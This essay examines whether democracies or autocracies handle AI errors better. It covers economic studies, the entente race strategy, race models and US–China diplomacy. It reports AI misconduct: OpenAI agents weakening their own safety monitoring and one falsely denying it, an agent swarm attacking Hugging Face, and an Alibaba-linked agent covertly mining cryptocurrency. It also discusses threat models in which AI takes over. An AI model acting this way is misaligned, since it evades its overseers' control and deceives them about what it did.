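The mistakes a government corrects are hard to count, so researchers have mostly compared regimes on broader outcomes. The best-known result is in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019), which covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* classifies each country in each year as a democracy or not, and identifies 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it.

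Dictatorships tend to fall during recessions, so new democracies often start out poor for reasons unrelated to democracy, and a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Acemoglu and colleagues dealt with this in three ways. They first compared countries after adjusting for each one's permanent characteristics and recent GDP, and found that democracy raised GDP per person by about 20% over 25 years. They then estimated how likely each country was to democratise, given its recent GDP, and reweighted the comparison accordingly, which gave 20% to 25%. Finally, they used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves. A wave among a country's neighbours makes it more likely to democratise for reasons outside its own economy, and this method gave about 25%.

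A gain of 20% over 25 years is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years, and only a little richer after 10 to 15. AI might transform an economy in less time than that.

The result is fairly strong because the methods agree, and China's rapid growth under one party does not refute it, since the result is an average. But the study supports the claim about mistakes only indirectly. Acemoglu and colleagues identified more investment, economic reform, better schooling and health care, and less social unrest as likely causes. They did not test whether democratic governments noticed their errors sooner.

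Studies of innovation are more closely related to technology, but their findings conflict. They test a claim associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, that open criticism helps a society find new ideas and discard bad ones. Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, found no direct benefit from becoming a democracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, found that democracy promotes innovation. Ahmed, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Democracy’s limited impact on innovation*, studied only developing countries and found no significant link. Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, tried to explain such conflicting results.

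| Study | Countries and years | Measure of innovation | Result for democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 156, 1964–2010 | Number, citations and originality of patents | No direct positive effect |
| Wang and colleagues | 132, 1980–2017 | Patent and trademark applications | Positive |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 61 developing countries, 2013–2020 | Global Innovation Index | No significant link |
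| Yoon and colleagues | 121, 2000–2010 | Patents granted in the United States | Positive through freer information only |

Yoon and colleagues separated two ways democracy might help inventors. It could improve business conditions, such as secure property rights and stable money, and it could make information freer, which they measured with an index of press freedom. They estimated that a country moving from clear autocracy to clear democracy would gain about 6% more patents through freer information and almost none through business conditions. Of the four studies, this one comes closest to testing whether open discussion helps, and it found a modest benefit.

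In the same data, Yoon and colleagues found that democracy was associated with fewer patents once they set the information route aside, which offset the gain from that route. Their total estimate was negative, though not clearly different from zero. An autocracy that allowed scientists to read and argue freely about technical matters might therefore get much of the benefit without holding elections. Patents also measure invention, which is a different skill from admitting that a technology such as a reactor has a flaw.

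### Would AI repair the autocrat's information?

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) argues that AI could remove democracy's advantage in processing information. He describes democracy and dictatorship as data-processing systems. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people, while a dictatorship gathers them in one place. In the twentieth century nobody could process all that information centrally, which he considers one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. Machine learning works better with more data, so a state that ignored privacy and put a billion people's records in one database might get better algorithms than its rivals. For example, a government that ordered everyone to have their DNA sequenced could, he says, gain an immense advantage in genetic research.

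In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed the historical explanations for democracy's success and concluded that better information processing is arguably the advantage automation is most likely to erase. He relies largely on Harari's essay for this conclusion, so the paper adds little independent evidence.

Harari's argument, however, addresses only one of the Soviet planners' two problems. They had to match the output of a vast number of factories with the needs of other factories and of consumers, which took more arithmetic than any office could do. A faster computer solves that problem, but it doesn't stop managers from reporting false figures. Planners depended on those figures, and managers' careers depended on meeting the plan. A manager had reason to understate what a factory could produce, to get an easy target, and then to overstate what it had produced.

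*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) bases its reply on the second problem. Officials distort the figures that affect their careers, and an AI system trained on those figures learns the distortions. It may then recommend policies that produce more of the same data, which seem to confirm that the policies work. Democracies also have biased algorithms but more ways to expose them. If a hiring program rejects applicants from one ethnic group, for example, the applicants can protest, sue or call a reporter. In an autocracy, leaders may never learn that the program is wrong.

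Sensors could get round some of the lying. A satellite can count ships in a port without asking the harbour master. But no satellite can photograph what people think of the government, or which minister ignored a warning. Harari is therefore more likely to be right about crops, traffic and disease, and Farrell and colleagues about opinion and blame. Several observations could show which of them is right more generally:

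| What to measure | If Harari is right | If Farrell and colleagues are right |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between official figures and independent ones, such as satellite data | Shrinks as the centre uses more AI | Stays wide for figures that affect officials' careers |
| Effect of giving the state's models more domestic data | Large improvement | Little improvement |
| Accuracy of those models in a political crisis | Holds up | Falls when it matters most |
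| Time leaders take to drop a failing policy | Falls faster in autocracies than in democracies | Stays the same or grows |

The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested the second and third of these for one use of AI, censorship. As Farrell recounts, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and scored them with a political sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company uses. People who have lived with censorship for decades avoid saying dangerous things in public, so a model that learns from their posts sees few examples of what it is supposed to catch. Adding more of the same posts barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which the Chinese state did not censor, improved the model considerably.

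In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang reports that accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased, and that it fell most in crises. Both results support Farrell and colleagues. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same limit on the AI tools that WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use to block posts before they spread. However, Yang and Roberts point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that free speech in democracies supplies data that help autocracies repress their own citizens.

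The finding may apply less to newer models. Developers train large language models on text from across the internet, including much uncensored Chinese text, which is similar to adding Twitter data to Weibo data. China's content standard restricts such data in public chatbots, but a security agency could use a model that never went through the approval process. Yang, in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, doubts that better algorithms, more computing power or more data would be enough. In any case, outside data help a censor recognise forbidden opinions but are a poor guide to how many people secretly hold them, which is harder to know.

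AI could also change the ruler's choice between loyal and competent advisers. An AI adviser like the one in RAND's *Authoritarian Advantage* scenario has no family to protect and need not try to take the ruler's job, so the ruler would no longer have to appoint mediocre ministers for their loyalty. But a competent adviser that was not aligned would pose the same kind of danger as the competent minister in Egorov and Sonin's model. Harari has since become less certain. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future?* reports that his 2024 book *Nexus* calls AI a mixed blessing for totalitarian rulers, because a surveillance system powerful enough to control everyone might also act against the ruler.

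### How bad news about AI travelled in 2026

The year's AI incidents are a more direct test, at least for democracies. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

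That is a real disclosure, since outsiders could hardly have discovered the false denial themselves, but it was incomplete. OpenAI gave California's attorney general a higher count, more than 80, because a public official was asking questions, though that count may measure something different. Noticing a problem was also not enough to correct it in time, since the July hack happened despite warning signs in May.

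The people affected by an incident sometimes learned of it late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Three months is a long delay when the software at fault can act within minutes. Once the news was out, though, the elected government came under pressure to tighten its rules, as defenders of democracy would predict.

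Employees are often the first to know of a problem, and OpenAI's treatment of three of them is harder to judge. On 9 October 2026 it announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

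Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared, but the dismissals could discourage reporting either way. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the affair had chilled open disagreement on safety. A colleague with a worry might now keep quiet, not knowing exactly which rule the three broke. The American constitution protects speech from the government but does not stop a private employer from firing someone. Democracy did give the researchers the freedom to contest the company's account in public, and a press that would print both versions.

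The most serious case occurred in the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike.

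Others involved have said little that would settle the matter. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A developer cannot correct its model after such a mistake without knowing whether the model contributed to it.

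Officials anonymously told reporters what went wrong, but their account cannot replace the evidence. The public does not know whether the armed forces have changed how they check targets, though Congress has the power to demand the findings. A democracy most resembles an autocracy in this area, because the officials who may have made the mistake can classify the record of it.

Veitch would see these cases as signs of a deeper failure. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), he argues that autonomous AI is becoming a power that law cannot classify as legal or illegal, because an AI agent is not a legal person and does not respond to punishment. He thinks authoritarian states are just as unable to hold it to account. But a court can act against the company instead of the agent, and if California's suit against OpenAI succeeds, Veitch's claim will look too strong.

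### What is known about China

China has no well-known counterpart to OpenAI's list of incidents, but Chinese researchers do sometimes report failures. Around the start of 2026, a team linked to Alibaba wrote in *Let It Flow*, a technical paper about an agent called ROME, that during training the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do either. The team learned of the problem from a firewall alarm.

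This may have been easier because an agent that mines cryptocurrency embarrasses its developers but not the Communist Party. A breach of a government database or a mistaken military strike would be a harder test, and little public evidence shows how Chinese institutions would handle one. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, so officials may learn of some failures sooner than American officials do, while the public, foreign governments and rival laboratories hear nothing. That would help the state fix a fault in one company's system, but other developers could learn from it only if officials passed the lesson on. Soviet officials failed to do this before Chernobyl.

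The shortage of Chinese incident reports could mean that fewer incidents occur, that companies detect fewer of them, or that someone conceals them. Counting published failures would make the more open country look more dangerous. A fairer comparison would start with incidents that outsiders can detect, such as an agent's attack on a foreign company, and measure how long each developer and government took to admit them. Researchers abroad can also test released Chinese open-weight models, but those tests can't show what earlier versions did inside the laboratory.

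## Rivalry between democracies and autocracies

A government that finds a fault in its most capable AI may decide not to stop and repair it, because a rival could use the time to catch up. The worse officials think losing would be, the more pressure they feel to carry on. Supporters of the entente strategy think losing to an autocracy would be catastrophic, and want democracies to get far enough ahead that they can be careful without being overtaken. Critics reply that trying to get so far ahead creates much of the danger.

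### The entente strategy

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply of chips, scale up quickly and delay its adversaries' access to the same equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. In time, even hostile governments would do better by accepting this offer than by competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

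Amodei gave fuller reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published early in 2026. His argument has five steps:

1. **AI gives decisive power.** Imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and far faster than ordinary humans, working for one country's armed forces. Countries without an equivalent could not defend themselves, because only comparable AI could stop the drones and cyberattacks.
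2. **Leads compound.** Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so whoever is ahead may pull further ahead.
3. **An autocratic leader would dominate.** It could repress its own people without needing soldiers or officials willing to do it, and might then rule other countries. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, autocracy and high-tech surveillance.
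4. **Democracies must therefore lead.**
5. **They should do it by denying chips.** China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and Amodei expects the critical period to fall within those years.

The conclusion depends on both of the first two steps. If leads did not compound, a Chinese lead of a few months might soon disappear. If AI did not give decisive power, even a lasting lead would be like a lead in any other important industry.

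Amodei thinks the stakes are too high for a country that fell behind in AI to rely on nuclear deterrence. He says powerful AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch, and that a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never produce a clear moment for a nuclear response. He is not sure of any of this.

Amodei also worries about a world in which several powers balance one another and each represses its own population. That is a reason to fear AI-enabled autocracy, but a weaker reason to race, since a government could probably repress its citizens with AI a year or two behind the best. An American lead would help people in China only if the coalition could use it to restrain their government, as he hopes.

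He admits that building AI carefully is in tension with staying ahead. His answer is that if chip controls slow autocracies down by a few years, democracies can spend part of that time on safety and still finish first. He would also limit how democracies use AI, allowing it for national defence except where it would make them more like their adversaries.

### Tegmark's reply

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark rejected the entente strategy soon after Amodei proposed it. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose if either one finishes. Tegmark thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He argues that if the West pursues an entente, China will race too, and both will skimp on safety. The winner's politics would then make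 no difference, because neither government would control the AGI.

Regime type is completely irrelevant only if AI is impossible to control. Tegmark's second claim, that racing makes loss of control more likely, does not depend on believing that control is impossible. Anyone who thinks a few more months of safety work could help has reason to accept it.

His alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for its own benefit, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. AGI would have to meet a numerical standard before anyone could deploy it, comparable to the requirement that a jet engine have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour. Once the United States and China both had such standards, they would share an interest in making other countries adopt them.

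This plan has the advantage that neither government has to trust the other at the start. But a government that doubted its rival's standards would still feel pressure to relax its own. The boundary is also harder to draw than it was in 2024, because the leading companies now sell general-purpose agents that can work alone for hours.

### Whose values the AI would have

The entente strategy also assumes that a democracy's AI would serve democratic ends. Developers give a model its aims through training, which Amodei himself describes as closer to growing something than to building it. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, an American company subject to American law, attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of aims that neither the company nor American voters had chosen. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents as a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, with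 members sacrificing themselves for the group.

Even a perfectly aligned AI system would follow the aims of particular people, who might be a few executives or officials. A country's lead in AI does not determine whose aims the system follows.

States can pass on some of their preferences to AI systems, as China probably does through its content rules. But a chatbot's refusal to discuss a dissident is little evidence of how a more capable system would act when running a laboratory or an army. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks supporters of the AI race why they assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

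### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the conflict between speed and safety as a game in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

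A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All choose the same *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε gets two effects:

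- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* × *s*, so the gain is ε*es*/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, a disaster is now likelier by ε, so the loss is ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting corners when the two are equal, which gives

*s* = μ / (*en*)

or full safety if μ is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone's capability is public. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

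| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race is always safest when neither side knows how advanced anyone is, including itself. This is awkward for proposals to have inspectors report on each side's progress. But when the sides are less hostile, it can be safer for both to know everyone's progress than for each to know only its own, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes trust harder to build.

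The public case contains an argument for Amodei's buffer. The most capable team always wins, and it can be as careful as its lead allows. Call the lead Δ. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety. To draw level it must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. These are equal when

*s* = Δ / *e*

so a larger lead means a safer winner. The enmity in this formula is the runner-up's, however, and the methods that widen a lead may also increase it. Suppose chip controls widen the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise Chinese enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader's safety is 0.4 both before and after, and the controls have achieved nothing.

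The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that making AI safer always slows development, although customers and generals both want reliable systems. It shows the direction of each factor's effect but cannot give real probabilities.

### When racing would pay

A second calculation shows what someone must believe to favour racing. Let a good outcome be worth 1 if a democracy leads and 0.3 if an autocracy does, and let a disaster be worth 0. Suppose that racing raises the chance that democracies lead from 60% to 90%. If there is no disaster, the expected value is

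- without racing: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72
- with racing: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93

Each figure must then be multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Racing is worthwhile only if that chance stays above about 77% (0.72/0.93) of its level without racing. For example, if the chance is 80% without racing, it must be above about 62% with racing.

The margin is very sensitive to the invented numbers:

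| Worth of the outcome if an autocracy leads | Racing raises democracies' chance from 60% to 90% | Racing raises it from 80% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 2% |

Someone who values a successful autocratic outcome at 0.8 should accept almost no extra risk from racing. Someone who values it at 0 might accept a lot, but only if racing greatly improves democracies' chances.

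A low opinion of the autocratic outcome also makes the race more dangerous. Valuing that outcome at 0.3 corresponds to an enmity of 0.7 in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If two teams have this level of enmity, μ = 1, and neither knows its own or the other's capability, the chance of avoiding disaster is 1/(2 × 0.7), or 71%. At an enmity of 0.2, neither team would cut corners. If disaster were certain to be avoided without a race, racing at an enmity of 0.7 would be a mistake, because its expected value would be 0.71 × 0.93 = 0.66, compared with 0.72 for not racing. A somewhat higher μ would make racing worthwhile again, so this example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't settle whether to race.

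The main camps dispute different numbers in the calculation. Tegmark disputes the chance of avoiding disaster, which he thinks racing would reduce to nearly zero. Chinese officials reject the 0.3 because they do not accept that Chinese leadership in AI would endanger anyone. Someone who dislikes China's regime could also doubt that figure, because how a state treats its own citizens does not settle how it would treat other countries.

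Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a lead in AI models brings domination. A country's strength also depends on manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics, and he says Amodei asserts the link between leading and dominating more than he demonstrates it. If Bauschard is right, it matters less who leads, and the values of 1 and 0.3 should be closer together.

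*Astral Codex Ten*, a blog popular with people who work on AI safety, disputes the rise from 60% to 90%. Its post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules are too small a burden to decide the race, and that it is unclear whether they would hurt or help. The post also predicts that China will do best at applying AI in factories, robots and weapons. A country might therefore have the best models and still lose the contest the entente strategy is about.

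### How large the American lead is

The size of the lead determines how much time democracies could spend on safety. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* brings together the main estimates. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds two months, because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer. In December 2026, Raschka estimated a gap of about three months, but he used a different index and only the latest open-weight model, so the estimates do not contradict each other.

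The gap in compute is much wider. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. That alone should give a lead of about 13 months. It calculates that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation.

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", which in cycling means riding behind the leader to save energy. Chinese laboratories can also wait for datasets to become cheap, read about methods that already work, and sometimes steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without such help.

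A slowdown might therefore shrink the American lead less than people expect. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy during that time, and the real gap might not shrink. Limits on American compute would shrink the lead more. If 16 times the compute, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead and every doubling counts equally, halving American compute would shorten the lead by about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

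AI already does much of the work of building AI, yet followers have kept up by copying. This weakens the second step of Amodei's argument, at least so far. The lead might still start to compound if laboratories stopped releasing their best models and used them only for their own research, because rivals would have less to learn from.

### The record of export controls

The United States began broadly restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and has since both tightened and loosened the restrictions. In December 2025, for example, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company had made the casings.

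Many people took the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model, released in January 2025, as proof that the export controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in a ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. He said that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek's model was on that trend. He expected the best models to become more expensive, because companies would spend their savings on more powerful ones.

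The compute gap is the best evidence that the controls work, but the controls are not its only cause. American companies have also spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and Astral Codex Ten notes that China has had no comparable boom. The controls have held back Chinese chips more than Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the state-run *China Daily* cited DeepSeek and Kimi K3 as evidence that the controls had failed.

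American developers are trying to stop the copying too. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these measures, and a grey market already resells access to Claude. A coding agent's actions are also hard to hide because it edits files on the customer's computer. One campaign linked to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering, the skill most useful for building better AI.

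Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese plan to follow closely behind the United States for about ten years while China's chip industry catches up. The controls may matter a great deal if transformative AI arrives within those ten years, but if it takes longer, they may have helped create a rival that no longer needs American chips.

### A proposal to slow down together

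Early in 2026 Amodei thought even a substantial slowdown in AI development was untenable because authoritarian countries would continue, but on 12 September he called for a slowdown. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because he feared that a swarm like the one in July could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He argued that slowing down in 2023 would have been pointless because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that another year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the risk.

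He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company and check that it keeps its promises.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

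The American lead of nine months is shorter than the "year or two" Amodei wants, and even a lead of 13 or 14 months would cover only the low end. If democracies alone slowed down for that long, they would probably lose their lead, unless the slowdown also held China back.

Amodei nevertheless repeated Anthropic's request for tighter chip controls on China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese officials and newspapers focused on this request. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *China Daily* complained that a safety framework without China could not be global, but also wanted the two countries to cooperate on risks that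 neither could manage alone.

Fear of a foreign victor exists in China too. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read blog post that he kept working because other companies would build the same models anyway. He added that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (translated in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). One post cannot show how common this view is in China, but Liu's reasoning resembles the American argument for racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this kind of enmity lowers safety.

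Other Chinese objections are more about timing. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies have less compute and think the point at which AI rapidly improves itself is still far off, so they see little reason to slow down now. Officials worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, emotional dependence on chatbots and social unrest. Chan thinks cooperation is most likely on cyberattacks and runaway systems, which both countries fear. Kendra Schaefer, a China analyst interviewed in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, also thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously, but says it will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

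Trump was also hostile, calling efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Amodei's competitors Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unrestrained race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect its position, though this does not make the warning false.

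*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still rejected a full pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead, so a deal with China was probably necessary. His group calculated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

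Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland and Amodei therefore agree that an autocratic victory would be bad. They disagree about how long alignment will take, and thus about whether a lead could ever be long enough to achieve it.

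### What the two governments have discussed

The United States and China reached one narrow agreement in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi held talks in May 2026 and met again in Washington in September, when they discussed a regular dialogue on AI that officials planned to start in November. Schaefer expected the two sides' different starting points to make a substantial dialogue difficult.

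Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there is more room for agreement on AI's role in nuclear forces than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would reduce the risk of accidental war, but it would not slow the race to build transformative AI.

A wider deal would have to include concessions to China. The law professor Peter Salib thinks Beijing will never accept terms that keep it permanently in second place. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) proposes that Washington prepare to throttle China's AI progress and use that threat to secure a slowdown by both countries. Democracies would have to be willing to give up some of the advantage that the entente strategy tries to preserve by restricting chips.

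Access to advanced chips could also be offered as a reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers international bodies modelled on nuclear inspection and non-proliferation, which countries would join mainly to get access to the chips. It warns that building these bodies may take years or decades. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems should rest with a body that involves the United Nations and is not limited to one coalition. Such a body might seem fairer to Beijing, but it would need more governments to agree.

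### Whether either side could keep a promise

An autocrat can make a promise quickly and then break it in secret, since few people are free to expose the violation. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme to make such weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did require inspections, and under it the Soviet Union and the United States together destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. The Soviet regime was basically the same in both cases, so verification seems to have mattered more than trust.

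Even inspections can end when relations collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, says the treaty became a "hollow shell" when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and that China has refused to engage while it expands its forces. Woolf (2026) notes in *Four options for arms control after New START* that when the treaty expired, both countries lost monitoring that had helped them avoid worst-case assumptions.

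Democracies find it harder to cheat on an agreement in secret, because their officials leak and their legislatures can investigate. Their weakness is that the next government may not want the deal. In 2018 Trump withdrew from his predecessor's nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. In 2026 he declined to extend New START, calling it "badly negotiated" and saying Russia was violating it, and asked for a better treaty. The Cipher Brief's *After New START* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, has found Chinese experts interested in unofficial talks about hotlines and nuclear risks. That interest could lead to formal talks, but the Chinese government has so far refused to discuss its nuclear programmes.

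AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains that new abilities can appear unexpectedly, and that researchers do not fully understand how performance depends on training compute. Inspectors would therefore struggle to know when to visit. The paper suggests building checks into AI chips themselves, much as Apple builds a separate security system into every iPhone. A chip might then help show whether its owner was keeping to an agreed limit.

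This would work best for large training runs, which need many advanced chips in one place. It would work less well against a country that made its own chips without the checks, or that learned to do more with fewer chips. China is trying to do both. An agreement would therefore be easier to verify while Chinese laboratories still depend on foreign chips, but that is also when Washington is most confident that it can win without one.

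## Surveillance, propaganda and automated force

People who fear an autocratic lead in AI worry partly about how a ruler could use the technology at home. Repression has always needed many people to watch for opponents, persuade everyone else that the regime deserves support, and make arrests or shoot if that fails. They all need pay and supervision, and any of them can warn a friend, do the job badly or refuse.

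In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. They could not prevent that autumn's protests in Leipzig, and on 9 October the security forces let about 70,000 marchers pass instead of firing on them. In China earlier that year, by contrast, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing, but the government replaced him and the army crushed the protests anyway.

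Governments could not monitor everyone when people had to do all the work. If each resident of a country of 100 million made 20 minutes of phone calls a day, listening to the resulting 33 million or so hours would take more than four million people working eight-hour shifts. Software can now transcribe calls and pick out the suspicious ones, though people must still decide what to do about them and carry out those decisions.

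Amodei argues that today's autocracies are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, because people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. An autocracy that relied on AI would not have this restraint. He names four tools that could remove it:

| Tool | Human work it would replace | What existed in 2026 | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Informers, wiretappers, patrol officers | Facial recognition, number-plate readers, databases that combine many kinds of record | A complete list of the government's opponents, including people who never voiced their views |
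| Propaganda | Party workers, editors, canvassers | Chatbots that shift opinions in a short conversation | A personal AI agent that can brainwash most people over months or years |
| Autonomous weapons | Soldiers and armed police | Drones under at least some human control, and software that proposes targets | Swarms of millions of drones that follow every citizen |
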